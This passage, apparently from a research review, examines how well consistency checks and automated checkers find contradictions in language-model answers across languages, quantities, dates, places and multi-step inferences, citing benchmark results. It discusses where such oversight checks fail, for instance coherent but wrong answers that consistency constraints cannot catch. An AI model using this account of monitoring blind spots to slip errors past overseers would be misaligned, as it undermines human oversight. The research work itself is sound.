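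Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no such gap, but it had also written the statements, which probably helped it. Qwen3 14B had the opposite bias and accepted only 22% of the true statements in Korean. If an overseer used these models to judge answers one at a time, Llama would rarely reject a Korean answer, and Qwen3 would reject far too many.

*SWORD* tests single statements rather than pairs, so it doesn't measure how often checkers miss contradictions. Similar evidence comes from programs that detect made-up content in a model's answers. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that detectors trained only on English did significantly worse in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu than detectors trained on the language being tested. Training one detector on all five languages removed most of the difference. The weakness therefore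 comes at least partly from the training examples, which developers can change.

The search for possible conflicts can also be less accurate across languages. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) tested how well language models matched claims with earlier fact-checks. The models' scores fell by about 4.5% on average when the claim and the fact-check were in different languages, and smaller models' scores fell the most.

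### Tests with pairs of claims

Most of these experiments measure whether a model gives the same answer twice or judges single statements correctly. Frade, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) tested contradiction detection more directly in *MultiCaption*. They collected 11,088 pairs of claims about images and videos, in 64 languages. A pair is contradictory if the two claims can't both be true of the same image or video.

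In one example, the original caption describes a picture released in May 2016 as a shipwreck off the Libyan coast. Later posts in English and Urdu use it to illustrate a 2023 boat disaster in Greece. To find the contradiction, a checker needs the premises that the claims are about the same picture and that a picture from 2016 can't show an event from 2023. The test supplies the first premise, much as Bowman and colleagues did by using captions about a shared photo. Frade and colleagues also removed pairs in which one claim openly denied the other, so the remaining conflicts are harder to detect from the wording.

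They tested several checkers on 4,920 pairs, about half of them contradictory, first in English translation and then in the original languages. Every checker in the table except the first was trained for this task, using translated pairs for the translation test and original pairs for the original-language test.

| Checker | Recall, translated | Recall, original | Precision, translated | Precision, original |
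|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no task training | 95% | 98% | 58% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | 87% |
| Gemma 7B | 99% | 97% | 72% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 99% | 80% | 67% |
| mDeBERTa, a multilingual classifier | 77% | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| mDeBERTa, previously trained on NLI | 65% | 62% | 81% | 84% |

Without task training, Gemma flagged every pair as a contradiction and Mistral flagged most of them, so Mistral's 98% recall is little evidence that it can tell contradictions from other pairs. After training, Mistral missed about 90 of the 2,415 contradictions in the original languages and raised about 360 false alarms. The NLI version of mDeBERTa missed about 920. Its training on ordinary NLI data didn't help on this task, since the plain version found more contradictions with fewer false alarms.

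Frade and colleagues conclude that multilingual training can make translation unnecessary. Their results support this for some checkers, but Llama's precision fell by 13 points when it worked with the original languages. The other results may overstate the benefit of multilingual training. About 73% of the pairs are in a single language, and the researchers note that most of the contradictory pairs are too. A checker that sees the original text could therefore learn that two claims in different languages usually don't contradict each other. Translation into English would remove this clue. If the higher precision of Gemma and mDeBERTa comes partly from this shortcut, they would do worse at finding contradictions between languages, which is what an overseer would want them for.

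The labels aren't perfect either. GPT-5 chose 2,072 of the 3,219 contradictory pairs in the whole collection, and about 89% of its choices matched human labels in a comparison.

In *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) had six small models label pairs of template sentences, with the two sentences in every combination of English, Arabic, German, French, Hindi and Swahili. Mixing languages often improved accuracy, which surprised the researchers. Gemma 7B, for example, rose from 17% with both sentences in English to 33% with an English premise and a Hindi hypothesis, but 33% is what guessing among the three labels would give. The 17% score suggests a systematic problem with the English pairs rather than an ability that Hindi brings out. Only Fanar 9B was clearly better than chance throughout,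 scoring about 41% to 67% on mixed pairs. The templates test formal logic, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can supply background premises.

*Cross-Document Cross-Lingual NLI via RST-Enhanced Graph Fusion and Interpretability Prediction* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the problem of searching through documents. Each of its 25,410 items combines two news documents in different languages with an English sentence. A checker must decide whether the sentence follows from the documents, contradicts them or does neither. The paper's system beat the best alternative by 3.5%. However, the checker only has to find conflicts between the English sentence and the documents, and GPT-4o wrote the sentences. None of these tests takes one model's answers to the same question in two languages, has people identify the real contradictions, and counts how many a checker finds.

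### When training makes languages agree

Developers can also reduce these contradictions by training the model to answer consistently. Von Rad and colleagues compared four ways of doing this, using 58,807 facts posed as multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. Before training, OLMo 2 7B chose the right answer in all 12 languages for 1.7% of the test questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 5.3%. Much of this failure came from missing knowledge, since the models got only about half the questions right even in widely used languages.

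DCO, a method that trains a model to give the same options similar probabilities in every language, improved consistency most. The share of questions that Qwen got right in all 12 languages rose by 6.5 points, and RankC rose by 5.9 points for both models. But when Qwen had to write an answer without seeing any options, its accuracy barely changed (−0.6 points in languages used for training and +0.1 in others). OLMo's accuracy on the same test rose by 6.3 and 4.0 points. The researchers suspect that DCO mostly shifts probability between answers a model can already reach, which helps only when the options are listed.

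A reinforcement learning method did better on Qwen's written answers, adding 9.4 and 8.2 points. It rewarded the model for each correct answer and added a bonus if all 12 were correct. Because the reward depends on correctness, it does not directly reinforce copying an error from one language into another.

Shared errors increased with DCO. The share of questions on which OLMo gave a consistent but wrong answer in all 12 languages rose from 1.5% to 4.1%, and for Qwen it rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. The figures don't show whether one language's error spread to the others, but training for agreement could easily have this effect. Correct agreement grew faster, so unanimous answers became somewhat more trustworthy, though they were still wrong about 39% of the time for OLMo, down from 47%, and about 20% of the time for Qwen, down from 24%. A consistency check can't detect any of these errors because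 the answers agree in every language.

Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian, without checking which answer was right. The most reliable method was to tell the model to answer like a typical person from the relevant country. On one set of German comparisons, this reduced the distance between the answers from 0.52 to 0.40. If the German answer was wrong, the English one became more likely to be wrong in the same way.

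He also tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it answers. This brought the answers closer in most comparisons but disturbed facts that needed no correction. In one test of such facts, the Bulgarian vector made the results worse for 182 subjects and better for 36.

An overseer who wants to use disagreement between languages as a warning sign should therefore find out whether the model has been trained or prompted to give the same answer in every language. If an earlier version is available, comparing its answers across languages could reveal questions on which the later model's agreement should be checked.

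## How do conflicts of quantity, time and place go unnoticed?

A checker often needs background knowledge to identify which unit, clock or region a claim refers to. Until it has done so, it can't apply the exact rules that may make numbers, dates and places seem easier to check than words. These rules are the same in every language. For example, parts have to add up to their total, and nobody can be in two cities at once.

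### One conflict of each kind

Two quantities have to agree when converted to the same unit, and each has to be within its possible range. Suppose one answer says that a car's fuel tank holds 50 litres, and another says that the driver put 20 US gallons into it at one stop. To notice the conflict, a checker has to know that a US gallon is about 3.8 litres, so 20 gallons is about 76 litres, roughly 50% more than the tank can hold. A checker that ignores the units compares 20 with 50 and misses the conflict.

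Claims about time must be consistent in both order and duration. Suppose one answer says that a ferry leaves Dover at 14:00 and reaches Calais at 15:30, both in local time, and another says that the crossing took 90 minutes. The answers seem to agree because the two clock times are 90 minutes apart. But French clocks are an hour ahead of British ones, so the ferry arrived at 14:30 British time and the crossing took 30 minutes.

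Statements about places can conflict because of rules about containment, distance or direction. "The company has never had an office in France" conflicts with "The company opened an office in Lyon in 2019", given the premise that Lyon is in France. Like the rule for Vyvanse, this premise works only one way, since a company that has never had an office in Lyon may still have one in Paris. Conflicts of distance usually need a premise about speed too. A van that was in Paris at noon can't be in Lyon at two o'clock, because the cities are about 390 km apart in a straight line and no ordinary van averages 195 km/h.

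### Why different numbers may not conflict

A difference between two numbers is weak evidence of a contradiction, because the numbers may measure different things. The 2008 program by de Marneffe and colleagues confused 32% growth in profits with 12% growth in orders, although a company can report both.

Figures for the same thing can also differ without conflicting. "More than 40 people" is compatible with "52 people", ten kilometres is about 6.2 miles, and two different death tolls may both have been right on the day they appeared. A checker that treats two numbers as contradictory has to assume that they measure the same thing at the same time, and that the gap is too large to be rounding. A checker that always assumes this will raise many false alarms, but one that needs the text to confirm each assumption will miss most real conflicts, because writers rarely repeat the date and definition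 of every figure.

### Contradictions far apart in a story

In a long text, conflicting claims may be thousands of words apart. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models contradict themselves when they write fiction. They gave a range of models 2,000 prompts asking for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. ConStory-Checker, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, then extracted suspicious passages, compared them in pairs and quoted the evidence for each error.

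It found 0.11 errors per 10,000 words in GPT-5's stories, 0.52 in Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 0.71 in GPT-4o's. Most errors were in factual details, which include quantities, or in timeline and plot. The timeline and plot category also includes abandoned plot elements, which aren't contradictions.

One of the timeline errors depends on a third fact. A box of books is labeled "Donations – 1983", but a character called Caroline remembers her grandmother donating them when Caroline was in middle school. The label and the memory conflict only because Caroline was in middle school in the late 1970s.

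Geographical contradictions appeared, on average, 31.0% of the story's length away from the facts they contradicted, and contradictions about dates or seasons appeared 29.7% away. In a 9,000-word story, either distance is about 2,700 words. The average was 23.8% for mismatched quantities but only 4.7% for slips in narrative perspective, such as a change from "I" to "he". A checker that compares only neighbouring passages would therefore miss many conflicts of time and place. These averages include only errors that ConStory-Checker caught, so they don't show whether it misses distant errors more often.

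To test the checker, the researchers had a language model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories, with 200 errors from each of five categories. They also paid two professional web novelists to look for errors in the same stories. The table gives the three categories that include conflicts of time, place and quantity.

| Planted errors | Checker's recall | Checker's precision | Writers' average recall | Writers' average precision |
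|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | 60.0% | 81.6% | 20.3% | 46.3% |
| World and setting, including geography | 57.0% | 91.2% | 9.0% | 68.6% |
| Facts and details, including quantities | 62.5% | 84.5% | 6.8% | 84.1% |

The writers' results are poor evidence of what careful readers can do. They earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, even though they had to quote both passages and write an explanation for every error. The results for facts and details also combine mismatched numbers with changed names and appearances, so they don't show how many numerical conflicts either the checker or the writers missed.

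ConStory-Checker's precision is probably lower on ordinary stories than on these, which contained five errors each, because most ordinary stories contain no errors it could find. One of the paper's examples of an error looks like a false alarm. In it, John goes to the cinema "yesterday", and "this morning" he tells his colleagues about last night's movie. Last night was part of yesterday, so the two statements agree.

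### Knowing a rule and applying it

A model can learn a rule about time and still break it in its answers. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision overruled the earlier one. They gave the models the full text of each later decision (median length about 17,600 words) and asked which case or cases it had overruled. One answer was that *Garland v. Washington* (1914) had overruled *Miles v. Graham* (1925), which is impossible because a court can only overrule a decision that already exists.

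The researchers also asked the models directly whether the earlier case in each pair had overruled the later one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered no all 236 times. But the answer about the 1914 case came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which answered no 92% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many answers like that one the models gave, so it doesn't show that the strongest models make the same mistake.

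Some models may also have rejected the impossible claims only because they rarely answer yes, which is enough to do well on questions where the answer is always no. When the researchers asked the question the right way round, so that the correct answer was always yes, Flash-Lite answered yes only 12% of the time. Qwen3 did so 1% of the time, yet it rejected 97% of the impossible claims. GPT-5 confirmed 75% of the true claims and none of the impossible ones, which is much better evidence that it took the order of the cases into account.

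A short program could catch the answer about the 1914 case by comparing the years in the two citations, but it would miss wrong answers that name a case from before 1914. For example, another response named *Rogers v. Peck*, from 1905, but *Garland* actually overruled *Crain v. United States*, from 1896.

Contradictory directions, like those of the three towns that each lie west of the next, can be harder to find. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* tested models on fictional maps, where GPT-4o detected 15% of the contradictions and o4-mini detected 99%. The prompt gave the steps from each place to the next, such as 5 units east and 2 units north. On a consistent map, the steps around any closed loop add up to zero. Suppose B is 5 units east of A, C is 3 units east of B, and A is 6 units west of C. Following these steps from A back to A leads to a point 2 units east of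 the start, so the three claims can't all be true.

Every list was contradictory, so these percentages don't show how often the models would raise false alarms on consistent lists. The test's 380 samples may also all be questions about a single contradictory list, since the paper's related tests used a map of 20 places, and 20 places form 380 ordered pairs.

GPT-4o probably missed the contradictions because it couldn't reliably combine the steps. In a related test with consistent lists of steps, it did about as badly as much smaller models, while o4-mini worked out almost all the directions correctly. With real American cities and states, many models made mistakes over the minus sign. Longitudes west of Greenwich are negative, so −91° lies west of −82°, although 91 is the larger number.

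Supplying the missing facts didn't make the models consistent either. The researchers trained two small models on the dates and coordinates of the people, artworks and places in the tests. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on these facts rose by 15 to 69 points, depending on the dataset, but its answers about order and direction remained roughly as inconsistent as before. Qwen2-7B also learned more facts, but its answers became more inconsistent on all five datasets.

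### Six questions about one deadline

An overseer can look for errors of this kind without knowing the right answers. Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) did this in *Time as Structure* with deadlines for claims to British employment tribunals. The basic period was three months "beginning with" an event such as the end of a job, which by convention means three calendar months less one day. If a job ended on 15 January, the last day to claim would be 14 April. A compulsory attempt at conciliation could pause this period.

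The researchers used six appeal judgments from 2025 and 2026, all later than the models' training data. They considered one of the judgments under two different laws, which made seven cases. For each case, they asked a model six questions:

- On what date, *p*, did the claimant present the claim?
- What was the deadline, *d*?
- What was the last date, *l*, on which the claim would still have been in time?
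- What is the verdict, *v*: in time or late?
- By how many days, *n*, was the claim late?
- Did the claimant comply with the time limit (*c*)?

Whatever the facts of the case, the answers have to satisfy four constraints:

l = d

n = p − d

v is "in time" if and only if n ≤ 0

c is "yes" if and only if v is "in time"

Suppose a model gives three answers: the deadline was 14 April, the claimant presented the claim on 20 April, and the claim was four days late. The dates are six days apart, so at least one answer must be wrong. The only background premises are the meanings of "deadline" and "late", which an overseer can apply without knowing employment law.

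The researchers first asked each question in a separate conversation, then put all six in one prompt. The table shows how many cases broke at least one constraint and how many verdicts matched the tribunal's. The totals vary because some answers weren't in a usable format.

| Model | Questions asked | Incoherent cases | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Separately | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
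| GPT-5.4 | Together | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Separately | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Together | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Separately | 4 of 4 | 1 of 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Together | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Asking the questions together removed every contradiction from the answers of GPT-5.4 and Gemma, but neither model got more verdicts right. A likely reason is that a model makes its later answers fit the earlier ones it can see. If it gets the deadline wrong, it can give a number of days and a verdict that match the wrong deadline. Three of GPT-5.4's seven coherent sets of answers had the wrong verdict, and the four constraints can't detect any of these errors.

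Seven cases are too few to show that asking the questions together makes a model less accurate, and GPT-5.4's score fell by only one verdict. The verdicts are also an imperfect measure, because people appeal against rulings they have lost, so a model can sometimes guess the original ruling from who appealed. But the results show that a model's answers can become coherent without becoming more accurate.

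An overseer who checks consistency to find errors should therefore ask the questions separately. The choice of questions matters too. In all four of GPT-5.4's incoherent cases, the number of days didn't match the dates, and in two of them the last possible date also differed from the deadline. But its verdict always matched its number of days, so an overseer who asked only for those two answers would have found no contradictions.

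The models also sometimes contradicted themselves within a single response. In another test, Zhyrko and colleagues asked them for the deadline, the verdict and the arithmetic together. In two of GPT-5.4's seven responses, the arithmetic showed the claim was late but the verdict was that it was in time. Across three GPT models, this happened in 6 of 21 responses, and no response judged a claim late when its arithmetic showed it was in time. The required format put the verdict before the arithmetic, so the models may have committed to a verdict before calculating.

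A larger test in the same paper used 190 pairs of events from legal documents. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, only one of which was true. Two models gave the same answer to both questions for 32% and 52% of the pairs.

In some studies, consistency and accuracy improve together. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, had models write and answer altered versions of a question, for example with "before" in place of "after", and then reconsider the original. On one test of event order, the share of question groups on which Llama-3-8B was inconsistent fell from 57.6% to 32.7%, and its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 75.9%. However, they counted a group as inconsistent if any answer in it was wrong, so the two figures tend to improve together. The four deadline constraints don't depend on the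 right answers, so they better test whether consistency improves accuracy.

A model's answers may be consistent because the model ignores time. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, report that a Mistral model named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan for 1970, 1992, 1995 and 2010. Only the answer for 1992 is right, but the four answers don't contradict one another. A checker would need a further premise to find a conflict, such as that Benazir Bhutto was prime minister in 1995.

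### What a constraint solver can detect

Once the claims are in the form of equations and inequalities, a solver can detect these conflicts exactly. Take four claims about one afternoon: a vote took place no earlier than 3 pm, a committee met after the vote, its meeting lasted two hours, and the meeting ended by 4 pm. With v for the time of the vote and s and e for the start and end of the meeting, all in hours, the claims are:

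v ≥ 15

s ≥ v

e = s + 2

e ≤ 16

The first three lines imply that the meeting ended at 5 pm or later, which the last line rules out. Any three of the claims can be true together, but a solver for linear inequalities like these will find the conflict among all four and can report which claims are involved. Claims that give only the order of events are even easier to check. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* describes a method that draws an arrow from each earlier event to each later one, so a contradiction appears as a closed loop of arrows.

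Programs that apply fixed rules to dates catch errors that can look absurd in a model's answer. In *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 whether the original *Ben 10* television series aired in the first to third years after 2000. It replied that the show ran from December 2005 to April 2008 and that this "clearly falls within the specified period from 2001 to 2003". The answer contained all the dates needed to reach the right conclusion. The researchers' program takes the start and end years from Wikipedia and applies fixed rules to them, so it correctly answers no.

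### Errors before the arithmetic

A solver's result is exact only for the formulas it receives. If a program translates the two claims about the ferry into formulas but leaves out the time zones, the solver will correctly report that the formulas are consistent and miss the real conflict. Approximate figures require a further premise about their range. If the meeting lasted "about two hours", somebody has to decide how much more or less than two hours to allow.

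Zhyrko and colleagues measured how much such a system depends on its inputs. In their main method, a language model or a rule-based program extracts dated events from a judgment, and a separate program calculates the deadline. When people had checked the facts first, the calculation reproduced six of the seven tribunal rulings and both deadlines that judges had stated. The remaining judgment lacked the conciliation dates the program needed.

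Without human help, the system did much worse. Two language models extracted facts from the full and the redacted version of each case, giving 28 attempts. The program abstained 14 times, usually because the event to count from was unclear. Of its 14 answers, 12 had the right verdict but only nine had the right number of days. In one answer with the wrong number of days, the system counted from the wrong event and treated an internal grievance as the tribunal claim, but the verdict was still right, so an overseer who checked only the verdict would have trusted it.

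The researchers also made 427 versions of the seven cases by changing the date of the event from which time was counted, along with the dates before it. Of the 286 versions that both methods answered, the system using Gemma got 90.2% right and Gemma alone got 61.2% right. But the system declined to answer a third of the versions. If unanswered versions count as errors, the system scored 60.4% and Gemma alone scored 64.6%. When the system had found the correct starting event, it was right 98.3% of the time. Otherwise, it was right little more than half the time. All the versions come from seven cases, so these percentages may not apply to other judgments.

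Contracts caused similar problems. A language model processed 41 contracts and extracted ten relations that a program could use to calculate a date, such as one month after a treaty enters into force. Only three were correct. The periods almost always matched the durations in the text, so the typical error was linking a period to the wrong event or to an unrelated clause.

The paper's most direct test of contradiction detection, a program that looks for conflicting dates and periods in pairs of documents, had the same weakness. The program found all five planted conflicts in the examples used to develop it, but only one of four in a new set, in each of three attempts. The extraction step caused every miss. It overlooked one event, and it named another in Dutch in one attempt and in English in the next. Four conflicts are too few to estimate a rate, but the Dutch name shows how a program can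 miss a simple conflict of dates when an event has more than one name.

Dates without a fixed reference point also often cause errors. "By 31 March" has no year, so a program has to take one from the rest of the document. When the researchers gave their date-reading program the same reference date for all the contracts, it assigned a date in 2020 to a document from 1984. Phrases such as "five years ago" depend on the date of writing, and language models also handle them poorly. When Wallat and colleagues replaced years in questions with such phrases, six models failed on between 28% and 50% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. All six could give the right year when asked directly which year was five years ago, so this is another rule that models can state but don't always apply.

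Even if a checker has every date right, it needs to know which rule each date belongs to. Zhyrko and colleagues found two documents with different review deadlines that didn't conflict, because each deadline applied only to its own protocol. A solver that assumed a single deadline for both protocols would have reported a contradiction.

Calculating every answer from the same extracted facts also makes a consistency check useless. The deadline program works out all six answers in one calculation, so they always satisfy the four constraints. If it starts from the wrong dismissal date, its six answers will agree with one another, but all except the date of the claim may be wrong. But the program lists the starting event, the rule and the dates it used, so a person can find the mistake by comparing them with the judgment.

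## Does detection get worse as more steps of inference are needed?

A checker that has every fact it needs may still have to combine several of them. For example, to detect that "the patient took no acetaminophen" in one summary contradicts "the patient took Panadol at noon" in another, a checker may need the facts that Panadol is a brand of paracetamol and that paracetamol is acetaminophen. Each inference or linked fact on the way to a contradiction is called a hop. In most tests, checkers do worse on conflicts that take more hops. But those conflicts also often appear in longer texts or involve harder topics, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline is due to the hops.

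### Errors that multiply

Suppose that a checker gets each step right with probability 0.9 and finds a contradiction only if it gets every step right. If the steps are independent, it finds about 73% of the contradictions that take three steps (0.9³) and 59% of those that take five (0.9⁵). With an error rate of ε per step and N steps, the general rule is:

P(found) = (1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN)

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves this rule for step-by-step reasoning, assuming that errors are independent and that the final answer is right if and only if every step is right, but either assumption can be false.

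Errors at different steps often have a common cause. A checker will probably know both facts about Panadol or neither, depending on whether it knows pharmacology. In the extreme case, a checker gets every step right in 90% of texts and every step wrong in the other 10%. Its accuracy per step is still 0.9, but it finds 90% of contradictions however many steps they take.

Early errors can also cause later ones. In experiments for *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers inserted errors into a model's record of its own earlier work. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn, and using a larger model didn't help. Qwen3 models that think before answering didn't show this effect.

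This matters less for contradictions, because if one error is enough to miss the conflict, later errors make no difference. The average accuracy per step includes steps after the first error, so multiplying averages underestimates the chance of completing the chain. However, the models also became less accurate as the context grew longer, which does reduce the chance of completing a long chain. Steps can also differ in difficulty. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) argues that when a model answers in a single pass, one step can be too much for it even before errors accumulate.

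A checker may also reach the right verdict without getting every step right, because some contradictions can be derived in more than one way. If it completes each of two independent derivations with probability 0.73, it finds the contradiction about 93% of the time. It may also flag a real contradiction for a bad reason.

### Contradictions that no pair reveals

Some claims conflict only as a group, like those about the three towns that each lie west of the next. A checker that compares claims in pairs will miss such a conflict even if it judges every pair correctly. Checking larger groups takes far more computation, since 100 claims form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four.

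Even groups of four may be too small. Suppose a conference had four talks and three time slots, and for every pair of talks somebody claims that the two were in different slots. These six claims can't all be true, because there are only three slots for four talks. But if we drop any one claim, the rest are consistent, since the two talks it mentioned can share a slot. A checker therefore has to consider all six claims together, along with the background premise that there were three slots. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) uses this construction to prove that pairwise checks are insufficient, since for any N of at least 3 there are N(N − 1)/2 claims that are consistent in pairs but not all together.

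*Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) points out that checking every pair also produces false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags one compatible pair in 1,000, it will raise about five false alarms on 100 consistent claims. At the same error rate, checking every group of three would raise about 160 more. The paper's system instead learns to judge a whole set of statements at once.

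Logic solvers can also test a whole set of claims. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) measures how often all of a model's answers to related questions can be true together, and how many answers would have to change to make them consistent. Changing one of the claims about the three towns would make that set consistent.

Comparing claims in pairs can still hint at a conflict that involves more than two. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) uses three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Two older ChatGPT models rated the consistency of each pair, and they sometimes gave low ratings to the first and third claims, which are compatible by themselves. The low ratings probably came from the models' background knowledge of the second claim, that the earth's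 sky is blue. The same method would probably work less well for an invented planet.

### Conflicts built from a knowledge graph

In *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) directly compared single-hop conflicts with longer ones. They used a graph version of Wikidata, in which each link is a fact such as "Moscow contains the Staroye Kryukovo district". They extracted parts of the graph with at most 15 links each and had OpenAI's o3-mini write facts that contradicted one or more of the links. Another model turned the original and altered facts into two short texts. Two researchers filtered out trivial or incoherent conflicts, leaving 1,080 pairs of texts with one to four conflicts each. The conflicts took a single hop in 492 pairs and more than one in 588.

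In one single-hop example, the first text says Hastings in New Brunswick overlaps Kings County, and the second says it doesn't. In a multi-hop example, the first text says Moscow contains the Staroye Kryukovo district. The second says Moscow borders Odintsovo and Odintsovo contains the district. These texts conflict only if neighbouring places never overlap, which neither text states. But the prompt told the models to "ignore what you know" and use only the two texts, so a model that followed it literally couldn't have used this premise.

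The table gives the results for pairs with one conflict. A model counted as identifying the conflict if it reported a conflict, and as locating it if it also pointed out all the conflicting passages.

| Model | Identified, single-hop | Identified, multi-hop | Located, single-hop | Located, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.7% | 23.5% | 38.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% | 59.5% | 62.6% | 31.8% |
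| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.8% | 41.0% | 48.1% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 70.7% | 78.9% | 54.7% |
| o1 | 87.0% | 36.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% |
| Mean | 70.9% | 46.1% | 63.0% | 32.7% |

All five models did worse on multi-hop conflicts, but the size of the drop varied greatly. GPT-4o-mini's identification score fell by 15 points and o1's by 51, although o1 is the reasoning model.

The means fit the multiplication rule well. A model that completes one hop 70.9% of the time should complete two hops 50% of the time and three hops 36% of the time. Most multi-hop conflicts in MAGIC link two or three facts, and the mean of 46.1% lies between these figures. The individual models fit less well. The rule predicts 66% to 76% for o1, about twice its actual score, while Llama and Mixtral did better than predicted. A success rate per hop therefore doesn't explain the results for most of the models.

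o1 may have scored low partly because it used a stricter standard for what counts as a conflict. Lee and colleagues found that it often answered "no conflict" in ambiguous cases. Their example pairs a text saying that A consists of B with one saying that A has C and that B is not part of C. Both texts can be true. A bicycle consists of wheels, among other things, and has a bell, but the wheels aren't part of the bell. If many of the multi-hop items are like this, o1 lost points for correct answers.

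The localisation scores fit this explanation. o1 correctly located 85% of the multi-hop conflicts it reported, compared with 77% for GPT-4o-mini and 53% for Llama. This suggests that o1 tended to report a conflict only when it had found a specific one, while Llama often reported one without being able to locate it. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the prompt didn't tell o1 to think step by step, but they didn't test it.

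Every pair in MAGIC contains a conflict by design, so the test can't measure false alarms. Testing localisation gives some protection against indiscriminate flagging, because a model has to find the right passages. But multi-hop conflicts usually involve more sentences, so they are harder to locate completely, even for a model that understands them.

The scoring rule is ambiguous too. Each model had three attempts at every item and scored 0 if it "fails to detect a conflict in any of the three attempts". This could mean that a model had to detect the conflict in at least one attempt or in all three. Llama's results are especially uncertain, because it gave no response in 47.4% of its attempts and the researchers scored only the rest.

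When a pair contained four multi-hop conflicts, o1 reported a conflict in 62% of cases. If it had an independent 36% chance of noticing each one, it would have noticed at least one in about 83% of cases. Its misses therefore seem to cluster in particular texts, though there were only 50 pairs of this kind. More conflicts also made it harder to locate them all, and o1 located all four in only 12% of these pairs.

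Three people who each reviewed 20 pairs identified 92.5% of the conflicts and located 83.3%. These rates are far higher than the models' averages, but the sample is small, and the paper doesn't separate the results by number of hops.

### Answering correctly when sources conflict

The models in MAGIC date from 2023 and 2024. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on questions whose sources conflict. Its ContextConflict dataset has 5,781 samples and six types of conflict. The table compares the three types that have a single correct answer. As before, "implicit" means the conflict takes at least two steps of inference.

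| Type of conflict | Implicit | Average pieces of evidence | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential | 25.4% | 5.66 | 44.3% |
| Misinformation | 37.1% | 2.66 | 61.5% |
| Temporal | 93.5% | 2.26 | 68.0% |

The models did best on temporal conflicts, which should have been the hardest if extra steps were the main difficulty. They did worst on inferential conflicts, most of which take at most one step to notice. The number of pieces of evidence fits the results better than the share of implicit conflicts does, but three types of conflict are too few to tell which of the two matters, and their topics also differ.

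For some inferential items, the researchers used medical cases in which two lines of reasoning led to different diagnoses, only one of which was correct. Anyone can see that the diagnoses differ, but choosing between them takes medical knowledge. But for many of the temporal questions, the researchers attached an explicit date to each statement, which may have made it easy to pick the right one.

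ContextConflict also doesn't measure how often models flag a conflict. A model can get full credit without noticing that the two diagnoses disagree if it happens to use the right source, and it gets no credit for noticing the disagreement if it then chooses the wrong diagnosis.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports results for six newer models on 41 questions about a set of fictional financial documents. The test's designers assigned each question between two and five hops. A typical task of this kind is to decide whether a fund may add to a holding on a given day. The model has to find the version of the fund's rules in force that day, the limit in those rules and the fund's value at the time, each in a different document.

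When the models had only the documents they needed, all six answered every two-hop question correctly. On five-hop questions, their accuracy ranged from 55.0% to 85.7%. When the relevant documents were mixed with others, it ranged from 38.1% to 71.4%.

This is the best evidence here that current models still struggle more with longer chains, but it concerns answering questions rather than finding contradictions. The test included only seven five-hop questions, each asked three times, and an audit showed that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how the automatic grader matched answers. The decline also wasn't steady. When given only the necessary documents, GLM-5.3 did slightly better on five-hop questions (85.7%) than on four-hop ones (82.3%).

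Extra documents could reduce accuracy as much as an extra hop. Anthropic's Fable 5 answered 96.3% of three-hop questions correctly when it had only the necessary documents, but only 81.5% of the same questions when it had all the documents.

### Long chains of artificial rules

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested 16 open models on problems that required no background knowledge. They gave the models rules about random symbols, such as "If X₀ then X₁" and "If X₁ then X₂", and the fact that X₀ holds. The models had to say whether the last symbol in the chain was "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

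With chains of 128 rules, all seven instruction-tuned models, which gave short answers directly, were right every time. The worst reasoning model got 70% right. If the accuracies of the individual steps multiply, even that model was about 99.7% accurate per step.

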